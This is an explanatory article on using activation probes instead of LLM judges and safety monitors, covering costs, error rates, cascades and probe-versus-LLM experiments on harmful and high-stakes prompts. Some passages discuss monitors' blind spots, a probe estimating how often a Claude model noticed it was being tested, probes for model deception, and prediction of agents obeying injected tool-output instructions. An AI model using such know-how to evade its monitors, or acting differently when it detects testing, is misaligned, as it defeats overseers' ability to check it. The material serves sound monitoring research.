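# Reading evaluation signals from a language model's activations instead of running a language-model evaluator

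## Probes, activations and language-model evaluators

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, write code and search documents, and they need to tell good outputs from bad ones. This work is usually called evaluation, or "evals", which OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes as ways of measuring and improving how well an AI system meets expectations. People can evaluate outputs by hand, but this is slow. Increasingly, a second language model does it, which requires another full run of a large program. A probe is a small classifier that works on numbers the first model has already computed, and for some questions it can return an answer with a tiny fraction of the computation.

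### What an LLM evaluator does

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a pair of headphones she has opened. The chatbot replies, politely and fluently, that she can have a full refund within 60 days. The shop's policy, which is in the chatbot's instructions, allows 14 days for opened goods. A keyword filter will not catch the error, because every word of the reply would be fine in an answer about another product.

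An LLM evaluator can detect when a shop's reply to a customer contradicts the shop's policy. An LLM evaluator is any language model that a developer has prompted or fine-tuned to read text and return a verdict or a score. It is usually called a "judge" when it grades quality, as here, and a "monitor" when it looks for harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version, which they use at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They append the text to a fixed prompt, pass the whole thing to a language model, and parse the response into a decision. The shop's prompt would contain the policy, the customer's question, the reply, and an instruction to decide whether the reply contradicts the policy.

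The shop can't use yes-or-no answers to rank its doubtful replies. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, get a graded score instead. They give the evaluator two continuations, one rating the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The score is the high-stakes continuation's share of their combined probability. If its log-likelihood is −2.0 and the other's is −3.1, the score is 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or 0.75. They also build fine-tuned evaluators by replacing the part of a model that turns its final vector into word predictions with a classifier, then training the whole model on labelled examples.

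Evaluators run often because the systems they check change often. A developer who tries 20 versions of a chatbot on 500 test questions has 10,000 replies to grade before release. After release, the number of replies to grade grows with traffic. Monitoring for harm is the most demanding case, since a system that samples one conversation in a hundred will miss most attacks. Kramár and colleagues point out that determined users can still get harmful responses from models trained to refuse them, so developers add a separate monitor. A monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of every interaction.

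### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The activations are the vectors for each token at each layer. Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that McKenzie and colleagues probe, has 80 layers, and each of its vectors contains thousands of numbers. The activations for a 20-token reply at one layer therefore form a table with 20 rows and thousands of columns.

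Because of the mixing, the vector at "60" in the chatbot's reply depends on the customer's question and the returns policy as well as the number itself. At some layer, the model may have computed a quantity that separates figures that match the policy from figures that don't. Researchers can use probes to test whether it has.

Probes were first used to study how networks work. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers, because they take readings at many points without affecting what they measure. On the network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. By the data processing inequality, no layer can add information about the image, so the deeper layers must have put the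 information into a form that a simple classifier could use. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand and debug networks, but they also noted briefly that a probe can test for any factor in any part of a model, including factors the network wasn't trained to label. Later researchers did this with language models. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier probes for deception, hazardous information and truthfulness, and compare their own probes with LLM monitors. Work by Kramár and colleagues contributed to probes that now run in Gemini, Google's public model. Anthropic used a linear probe to estimate how often one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, registered that it was in a test. The estimate was 8 to 17% of the time, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Errors matter more when probes are used to check a model's replies. A researcher who finds nothing at layer 12 still learns something about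 that layer, but a probe that finds nothing in a wrong reply about headphones lets the reply through to the customer.

### Building a probe

Suppose the shop wants a probe for replies that contradict its policy. It first needs labelled texts, say a thousand past conversations, each marked 1 if the reply contradicts the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Staff can supply the labels, though in practice an LLM often does. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training examples and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They discarded examples with ambiguous scores of 4 to 7 and any that GPT-4o rated with low confidence. They labelled their test data the same way and checked subsets by hand. In such a set-up, an LLM evaluator still labels the training set once, and its mistakes carry over to the probe.

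The shop then runs the conversations through the chatbot's model and stores the activations at one layer. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest for each candidate layer.

Now comes the fitting. The standard probe is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

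Here x is an activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, to minimize the total cross-entropy loss. A text with label 1 adds −ln(score) to this loss, and a text with label 0 adds −ln(1 − score). For example, a contradictory reply adds 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. They also warn that a probe with very many inputs can fit chance patterns in its training set, which is why developers test it on texts outside that set. Some researchers average activations instead of fitting weights. In a toy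 example from Astral Codex Ten, a three-neuron model's activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on text about cats, and that vector becomes the "cat direction" to compare with new activations. The blog adds that such a probe is only as good as the contexts used for the average, and the same is true of the texts used to fit weights.

The formula gives a number for each token, but the shop wants one for each reply. The aggregation is the rule that turns the token numbers into a single number for the reply. For a small example, suppose that each vector has three numbers, the reply has four tokens, and training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5.

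| Token | Activation x | w·x + b |
|---|---|---|
| refund | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 |
| within | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| 60 | (1.8, 0.0, 0.8) | 3.5 |
| days | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.1 |

For "60" the sum is 2 × 1.8 − 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 3.5. The mean of the right-hand column is 1.15, so the reply's score is sigmoid(1.15), or about 0.76. Averaging the four vectors first, to (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and applying the weights once gives the same 1.15. The shop flags any reply that scores above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the reply about headphones, and a member of staff can correct it.

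The choice of aggregation can reverse that verdict. If the same four tokens appear in a 40-token reply where each of the other 36 comes out at −1, the courtesies outweigh the wrong figure, and the mean drops to about −0.79 and the score to 0.31. Taking the maximum over tokens gives sigmoid(3.5), or 0.97, for both the long and the short reply, but then a single odd token is enough to flag a harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues found that rules using every token, such as the mean, worked best for spotting high-stakes conversations, and that using the last token alone did consistently badly. They attributed this to the label, which often depends on the whole conversation. A wrong number of days is a more local fault, so the shop might well find the opposite. Developers also use learned weights and sliding windows, and some replace the linear formula with a small neural network.

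### Counting the mistakes

The table below lists ten replies, each with the probe's score and the correct label as a careful human reader would judge it. The reply about headphones is the second.

| Reply | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | contradicts policy |
| 2 | 0.76 | contradicts policy |
| 3 | 0.71 | correct |
| 4 | 0.64 | correct |
| 5 | 0.58 | contradicts policy |
| 6 | 0.38 | correct |
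| 7 | 0.30 | contradicts policy |
| 8 | 0.22 | correct |
| 9 | 0.15 | correct |
| 10 | 0.09 | correct |

At a threshold of 0.5, the shop flags the first five replies. These include two of the six correct replies, so the false positive rate is 33%. The shop misses one of the four contradictory replies, reply 7, so the false negative rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positives but doubles the false negative rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every contradiction but flags half of the correct replies. No threshold brings both rates to zero, because correct replies 3 and 4 score higher than contradictory replies 5 and 7.

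AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a positive and a negative case. Replies 1 and 2 each outscore all six correct replies, reply 5 outscores four of them, and reply 7 outscores three. The positive case therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

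AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it can mislead a buyer when used alone. If the shop sends 10,000 replies a day and 1% of them contradict the policy, the threshold of 0.5 would flag 75 bad replies and 3,300 good ones. Even a false positive rate of 1% would mean 99 false alarms a day, against at most 100 real faults. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues also report the share of cases each method detects at a false positive rate of 1%. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds that minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. The tolerable false positive rate depends on what happens after a flag, since blocking a customer's question by mistake is worse than sending it to a second, more careful check.

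### Whose activations, and who can get at them

So far the shop's probe has worked on the chatbot's own activations, which makes it an own-model probe. The model under evaluation already produces these activations while reading the question and writing the reply, so the only extra work is the probe's arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues explicitly assume that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering users, so its activations require no additional computation. Their experiments use existing datasets, and the saving they calculate applies to a deployment where that assumption holds.

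A reader-model probe uses activations from a different model, which someone runs over the finished text only to obtain them. The shop could pass each conversation through a small open model and fit its probe there. This extra pass takes considerable compute, but less than an evaluator that reasons its way to a verdict, because the second model doesn't have to write anything. If the chatbot's model computed something at odds with "60 days" on its way to writing it, an own-model probe might detect that. A reader model, like an LLM evaluator, receives only the text.

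Which kind of probe is possible depends on access to the model. Developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read its activations. Since November 2026 some outside assessors have worked under agreements that give them access inside a closed developer. The interpretability company Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is to apply its tools to OpenAI's internal models, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A customer who only calls a closed model through its interface receives text and has no activations to probe. If the shop rents its chatbot that way, it can fit a reader-model probe on its transcripts or keep paying for an LLM evaluator, but it can use an own-model probe only if the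 supplier builds one.

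## What a probe costs and what it saves

An own-model probe saves the evaluator's entire run, less the probe's own arithmetic. Both amounts follow roughly from the sizes of the models.

### Counting operations

A forward pass (one trip through all the layers) takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, because nearly all the parameters are matrix weights and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in every layer, which grow with the length of the text, so 2N is too low for long documents.

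A linear probe computes w·x + b. If the activation x has d entries, this takes d multiplications and d additions, or 2d operations per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model with d = 8,192, the sums are:

- forward pass: 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token
- linear probe: 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token

The model does about 8.5 million times as much computation as the probe. Even an evaluator with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations per token, about a million times as many as the probe.

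Suppose each of the shop's conversations is 500 tokens long, including the returns policy, and the evaluator's instructions add another 200. The table shows the computation needed for one conversation.

| What runs | Tokens | Operations | Relative to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot itself (70 billion parameters) | 500 | 70 trillion | 100% |
| Linear probe on the chatbot | 500 | 8.2 million | 0.00001% |
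| Linear probe on an 8-billion reader model | 500 | 8 trillion | 11% |
| 8-billion evaluator, one-word verdict | 700 | 11 trillion | 16% |
| 8-billion evaluator, 300 tokens of reasoning first | 1,000 | 16 trillion | 23% |
| 70-billion evaluator, one-word verdict | 700 | 98 trillion | 140% |

Compared with an evaluator of the same size, a reader-model probe saves only the computation needed to process the evaluator's instructions and generate its output. If the probe uses a middle layer, a developer can halve the reader model's computation by stopping it there. That still leaves 4 trillion operations, about half a million times what the own-model probe needs.

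### Why the price gap is smaller

Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as an LLM classifier. That saving is large, but far short of the millionfold ratio calculated for a linear probe. Part of the difference arises because their probes are not linear and first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. With d = 8,192, the first layer alone has 819,200 weights and takes 1.6 million operations per token, a hundred times as many as a linear probe. Against an 8-billion-parameter evaluator, the ratio falls to about 10,000. Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so the match with the reported figure may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much a slightly more complex probe reduces the theoretical ratio.

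Operation counts also leave out the time a graphics processor (GPU) spends starting each step and moving data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives timings for a linear probe that reads every layer at the last token of the prompt. The probe adds 0.38 milliseconds on Qwen3-1.7B, where it has 59,392 inputs, and 0.69 milliseconds on Llama-3.3-70B, where it has 663,552. Eleven times the arithmetic takes less than twice as long, so most of the delay must be independent of the probe's size. The paper reports an overhead below 1%, which is reasonable for any reply longer than about a dozen tokens, since the model needs 5 to 50 milliseconds to write each token.

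An evaluator that reads a long text and returns one word uses the GPU efficiently, because almost all of its work is processing the prompt. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that a server can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the GPU mostly waits for data from memory.

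Kramár and colleagues treat the tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses for reasoning as free, so their comparison makes the model look cheaper to run than it is.

### Measured overhead

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of the time and memory it takes to read activations. Gao attached a hook, a piece of code that copies a layer's output while the model runs, to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The hook added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together. These timings cover only the copying, not the probe. The copied activations took up between 4 and 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the text.

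*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a complete system in which a probe scores the output of Ling-3.0-flash as the model generates it. The probe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% with one request at a time and by 0.45% with 32 at once. When it also scored the prompt, the wait for the first token grew by between 0.86% and 2.25%. The relative overhead did not rise steadily with load.

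A supplier may want separate probes for spam, toxic language, several kinds of misuse and a dozen customers' policies, so one probe is rarely enough. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested 1,000 at once on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers. Its own probes are short logical rules that combine yes-or-no values with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. The values come from a few features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The average rule uses 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates, so a person can read all of it.

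Spanioli and David compared these rules with ordinary logistic probes, which use the linear formula. Some of the logistic probes ran only after the server had stored the activations from every layer. Others added up their scores layer by layer, so the server could discard each activation after use. The table shows how much of its normal output the server maintained with 1,000 probes running, and how much memory it had left for conversations in progress.

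| 1,000 probes of this kind | Output kept | Conversation memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, one layer, last token | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Logistic, all layers, last token, activations stored | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| Logistic, all layers, last token, scored layer by layer | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| Logistic, all layers, mean over tokens, activations stored | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Logistic, all layers, mean over tokens, scored layer by layer | 95.8% | 99.3% |
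| GateWatch, all layers and tokens | 97.1% | 99.8% |

The operation count underestimates the slowdown in the first row. A thousand logistic probes at one layer need about 7 million operations per token, or 0.04% of Gemma-2-9B's 18 billion, but they reduced the server's output by 1.5%, nearly 40 times as much. Storing the activations of all 42 layers reduced output by 7.2% before any probe used them. So the number of probes matters less than where they read and what the server has to store.

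GateWatch trades some accuracy for efficiency. Over 24 classification tasks, its five-gate rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, while the best conventional activation probe for each task averaged 83.8%, even though the conventional probes used only one layer. The headline serving result also comes from a narrow test. Spanioli and David ran it on one GPU with one model, gave the all-layer logistic probes random weights, and used 48 real GateWatch rules plus synthetic variants to reach a thousand. These choices should have little effect on the measured overhead, but the test does not measure how well a thousand useful monitors would perform together.

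Overheads become serious when a developer moves activations off the GPU. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown from exporting every layer's activations to main memory. Standard hooks in PyTorch, the usual software for building these models, made batch jobs 34% to 60% slower when placed at seven points per layer. With vLLM-Hook, an add-on for a popular serving program, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. The GPU had to stop for each copy, and the hooks also prevented it from saving time by replaying pre-recorded sequences of instructions. The team's own library copies activations to a buffer on the GPU and transfers them in the background, which cut the overhead to between 0.4% and 6.8% for batch jobs and about 6% for live traffic. A probe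 that runs on the GPU and sends out a single score avoids most of this data transfer.

An evaluator occupies memory even when it is idle, which operation counts don't measure. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with probes attached needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of GPU memory. The same chatbot with a separate safety model in front of it needed 8.0 to 22.8 GB, with the highest figure for Meta's Llama Guard 3.

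### Labels, storage and new model versions

Developers can use an LLM evaluator as soon as they have written its prompt, although careful developers will test it on labelled cases. To train a probe, they must have labelled cases from the start. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled.

The number can be much smaller for an easy concept. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied the case where the target is rare and harmless examples are plentiful. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) worked better than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. Among the five best kinds of probe, it raised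 AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost vanished. For the shop, ordinary correct replies are therefore worth collecting when it has found only a few bad ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, and raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 10 percentage points. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made results worse, probably because the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style. They point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern model and that they probed only one layer per model. They also kept only cases where the model could already give the right answer, which removes some of the difficult ones. Detecting a subtle contradiction of a returns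 policy may well take more labels.

A shop that can train a probe on five bad replies still needs dozens more labelled replies to find out whether it works. If the probe catches all ten bad replies in its test set, it could still miss as many as 26% of bad replies overall, at the usual 95% confidence level. Gao calculates that setting a threshold that guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, which also have to be labelled.

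Storage depends on how much the developer keeps. The shop's thousand training conversations contain 500,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations fill about 8 GB, and all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B would fill about 650 GB. If the shop has already decided to average the activations over each conversation, it can store one vector per conversation, which takes only 16 MB per layer, but then it can't try the maximum later without running the model again. Smaller models also produce a lot of data. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model took 24 MB for each 96-token sample. Goodfire collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and needed about 33 TB after compression. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000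 tokens per second, so the job would have taken two and a half days on that machine.

Training a probe on long texts can be expensive because their activations take up so much memory. Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that worked on prompts of up to a million tokens. The activations for such long prompts did not fit in their processors' memory, so they had to keep swapping data in and out, and training cost 22 times as much as it did on short prompts. They got a similar error rate by training only on short prompts and changing how the probe aggregated information across tokens.

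The shop has to repeat much of this whenever its supplier updates the chatbot. A probe's weights apply to the coordinates of one network, and further training can change what those coordinates represent, so the old probe may score even identical text inaccurately. Gao lists this loss of accuracy as a separate problem from fitting a good probe initially. The shop must run its labelled conversations through the new model, refit the probe, choose a threshold and test it. It can reuse labels about the text, such as whether a reply contradicts the policy, but if the new version behaves differently, it needs new labels for the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse. An LLM evaluator avoids most of this work because its prompt does not depend on which model wrote the reply.

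Whether a probe is worth building depends on these fixed costs. Let F be the cost of preparing a probe for one model version, and let c_evaluator and c_probe be the cost of checking one text with each method. The shop recovers F after checking F / (c_evaluator − c_probe) texts. If preparation costs $2,000, the evaluator costs $0.002 per reply, and the probe's cost per reply is negligible, the shop breaks even after a million replies. At 10,000 replies a day, that takes 100 days. If the supplier updates the model every two months, the probe will be obsolete before then. A company with a hundred times the traffic would break even in a day.

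### Sending only some texts to the evaluator

A developer does not have to choose one method for every text. In a cascade, the probe scores everything and the evaluator checks only the share q that the probe passes on. The average cost per text is

C = c_probe + q · c_evaluator

If the evaluator costs $0.002 per reply and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, running the evaluator on all 10,000 daily replies costs $20. If the probe passes a fraction q = 5% of them to the evaluator, the probe costs a fifth of a cent per day and the evaluator costs $1, about a twentieth of the original bill. A probe ten times as expensive would add less than 2 cents per day, while doubling q would add a dollar. With a probe this cheap, the total cost falls by a factor of nearly 1/q, so a more expensive probe is worth paying for if it sends fewer replies to the evaluator. Kramár and colleagues report a cascade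 that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which by this formula implies a q of about 2%.

The cascade saves much less with a reader-model probe. By the operation counts above, an 8-billion-parameter reader model uses about 71% as much compute as an evaluator of the same size. The texts passed on to the evaluator add 5%, so the cascade uses about 76% of the compute needed to run the evaluator on every text.

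When harmful or faulty texts are rare, q depends mostly on the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the shop's probe flags 3,375 replies a day, and sending them to the evaluator costs $6.75. If a better probe caught the same 75 bad replies with a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag 174 replies a day, and the cost would drop to 35 cents.

In both versions, the evaluator can't catch the 25 bad replies that the probe missed. A cascade like this can't detect a larger share of bad replies than its probe does. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. Their system clears texts with low scores, flags texts with high scores, and sends only those in between to the LLM evaluator. This saves evaluator calls on texts with low or high scores, but the evaluator never checks the probe's confident mistakes.

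### What activations can contain

A model's activations come from a fixed calculation on the text and the model's weights. Models choose their words partly at random, but each chosen word becomes part of the text before the next calculation. Anyone with the complete text and the weights can therefore reproduce every activation, so the activations contain no facts about the customer, the policy or the world that aren't already in the text or the weights. People sometimes describe activations as a view of something the text conceals, which is only partly right for this reason.

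Gao states this as a proposition. Let O be everything visible to the model, A = f(O) the activation, and Y the label to predict. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that for someone who already has O, A adds no information about Y. The proof takes one line: any rule h that uses the activation can be rewritten as h(f(O)), a rule that uses the text. The best possible classifier of the text is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

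The proposition has two conditions, and often neither holds in practice. The first is that O includes everything the model received. If the shop shows its evaluator the customer's question and the reply but not the policy, a probe on the chatbot has an advantage, because the policy affected the activations. The shop can remove that advantage by adding the policy to the evaluator's prompt.

The other condition, that the classifier of the text can be any function, even one that contains a full copy of the chatbot, is harder to get around. Real evaluators are limited. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to find them. Similarly, a text may determine an answer that the chatbot's model has already computed but an evaluator fails to work out. A probe can reuse that work, so its advantage is a saving in computation,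 even when it looks like extra knowledge.

A language-model evaluator is at its greatest disadvantage when the question is about the model that processed the text. Suppose a policy sets a 14-day limit, but two chatbots both write "60 days". One represented the limit incorrectly, while the other represented it correctly but still gave the wrong answer. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the identical answers, but the chatbots' activations may differ.

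Gao tested whether a probe could predict if Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. The probe used activations from before the model had written anything, while the text method used the words of the request and three forecasts by a much larger Qwen model. On requests that did not appear in the training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.942 and the text method 0.907. Another experiment tested whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. There the activations scored 0.803 and the text method 0.786, and combining them gave no reliable gain. A model's own activations can therefore help to predict its behaviour, but the benefit has to be measured for each question. Another text-based method might still match the probe, since Gao compared it with only one set of text features and one Qwen model.

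### When an LLM is the better classifier

Josh Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes with Kramár, thinks that someone who needs to classify text should usually use an LLM. For small jobs, the costs above support his view. A shop that wants to grade 500 test replies once, at $0.002 each, would spend about a dollar on the evaluator and far more on labels for a probe. An LLM evaluator is also easier to adapt. If the shop decides to check for rudeness as well, it can add a sentence to the prompt.

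One of Engels's four exceptions is efficiency, provided the probe works on the model that is already running. He also favours probes, or other methods that look inside the model, for questions where the model's output may not be trustworthy, such as whether it is being deceptive or has noticed that it is being tested. The two chatbots that both write "60 days" present the same problem.

His other exceptions concern knowledge that the LLM has but prompting doesn't bring out well. Sometimes the developer can't describe the right cases precisely enough in a prompt but can recognise them, and so can label examples to train a probe. The shop's staff, for example, might agree on which replies are "too pushy" but be unable to write a definition that an evaluator applies as they would. In other cases, the model's stated confidence doesn't reliably reflect how strongly its activations separate true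 from false, and a probe may give a better calibrated score. When a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the replies scored at 0.8 are positive.

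## Experiments on spotting harmful and high-stakes conversations

Several teams have tested probes and LLM monitors on the same labelled conversations, outside any live product, to measure how much accuracy a developer loses by using a probe, which costs less to run. Some found a modest loss and others found none, and much of the difference comes from how much work each team put into the LLM monitor.

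### Invented training data, real test conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which an LLM's words or actions could have serious consequences. Medical and investment advice are typical cases. The user may be doing nothing wrong, so a flag means only that the conversation deserves a closer look.

GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 8,000 training examples. When the team asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, certain words revealed the label. The team then had it invent pairs of situations and write a message for each, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. In one pair, residents of a coastal town want evidence against a chemical plant that is dumping waste, and a teacher wants to revive interest in a school composting project. The messages vary in tone, length and style, and are written in English, French, German and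 Hindi. A classifier that only counted words still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. The team used it to find the words that best predicted the label and removed examples that contained them.

The test data came from six existing collections:

- 2,984 conversations with harmful requests (Anthropic's HH-RLHF)
- 1,513 prompts written to provoke harmful answers (Aya Redteaming)
- 734 exchanges in which a model uses software tools (ToolACE)
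- 604 medical reports
- 540 social media posts about mental health
- 86 conversations between doctors and patients

Half of each test set was high-stakes. The training examples averaged 99 tokens, while test-set averages ranged from 23 to 804, so the probes had to work on text quite unlike their training examples.

The team compared six aggregation rules on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, including the maximum, the last token and the highest average over a 40-token window. The best three use every token. One of these is the mean. The "softmax" rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The "attention" rule learns the weights separately, with two lists of numbers, q and v, in place of the single list w:

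score = sigmoid(Σ aₜ (v·xₜ)), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v·xₜ measures how high-stakes the token looks, and aₜ is the token's share of the total weight. In one example, "jammer" received a high-stakes score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. The three rules performed similarly, with attention ahead on the development data and softmax slightly ahead on the test data.

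The team compared the probes with Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 1, 12 and 27 billion. It prompted all six models and also fine-tuned the four smaller ones on the synthetic examples used to train the probes. The best probes beat the 1-billion-parameter models, roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion, and did worse than the largest prompted models. The table shows the mean AUROC over the six test sets for the two models for which the paper compares a probe with the same model used as an evaluator.

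| Model | Probe on its activations | Same model, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 |

Probing beat prompting on the smaller model, and prompting beat probing on the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a stronger model would plausibly be better able to express in its answers what its activations already represent.

The probe needs about a millionth of the computation of the mid-sized LLMs it matches, leaving out the cost of training.

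The gap in AUROC is only 0.013, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best LLM caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the LLMs could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable.

The probes' results also varied widely between test sets. They beat every LLM except Llama-3.3-70B on Aya Redteaming, but on the mental health posts they did worse than almost all the LLMs, including models with a billion parameters. The team doesn't know why the probes did poorly on those posts, though it found many false alarms on short fragments with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" Hand-written tests exposed other weaknesses. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery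 through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the team deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 real, labelled conversations from the target collection raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it passed 0.97, higher than any of the prompted LLMs scored. The shop could therefore start with invented conversations and add real ones as its staff label them. However, the team didn't give the fine-tuned LLMs the same extra examples, so we can't tell from this experiment which method would have gained more from them.

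### Combining the probe with an LLM

McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. They ranked all the conversations by probe score and sent those closest to the middle to an LLM, because the probe was least certain there. They averaged the probe's and the LLM's scores for these conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest.

For most LLMs, this gave better results with the same amount of computation, or equal results with a third to a half as much. Running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on every conversation gave no better results than a cascade that ran it on 40% of them. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to the probe improved the results even though it did worse than the probe when used alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 conference paper, also found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. But averaging in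 a bad enough score does harm, and a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the results much worse. No cascade beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although some came close with much less computation.

The routing rule depends on a test set in which half the conversations are high-stakes. In such a set, high-stakes and ordinary conversations mix in the middle of the ranking. If only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the middle is full of ordinary ones, and the doubtful cases lie near the top. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this rule for a live system.

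### Fine-tuning the evaluator on the same examples

Comparing a probe with a prompted LLM favours the probe, because it learns from thousands of labelled examples while the LLM has to guess the labeller's criteria. A fairer comparison is with an LLM fine-tuned on the same examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison, run at Anthropic with models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

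The experiments tested detection of prompts that seek help with biological weapons, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote them from a list of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers disguised many of them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in familiar and new disguises. Another 2,500 came from people hired to attack an earlier system and had drawn harmful responses from its model. The harmless test prompts included many that only look dangerous.

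The separate classifiers were smaller language models that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the model they guarded. The team scored every method by the area under a curve of detection rate against false positive rate. They plotted the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. An ordinary AUROC would mostly reflect false positive rates too high for any product.

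| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1%* | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
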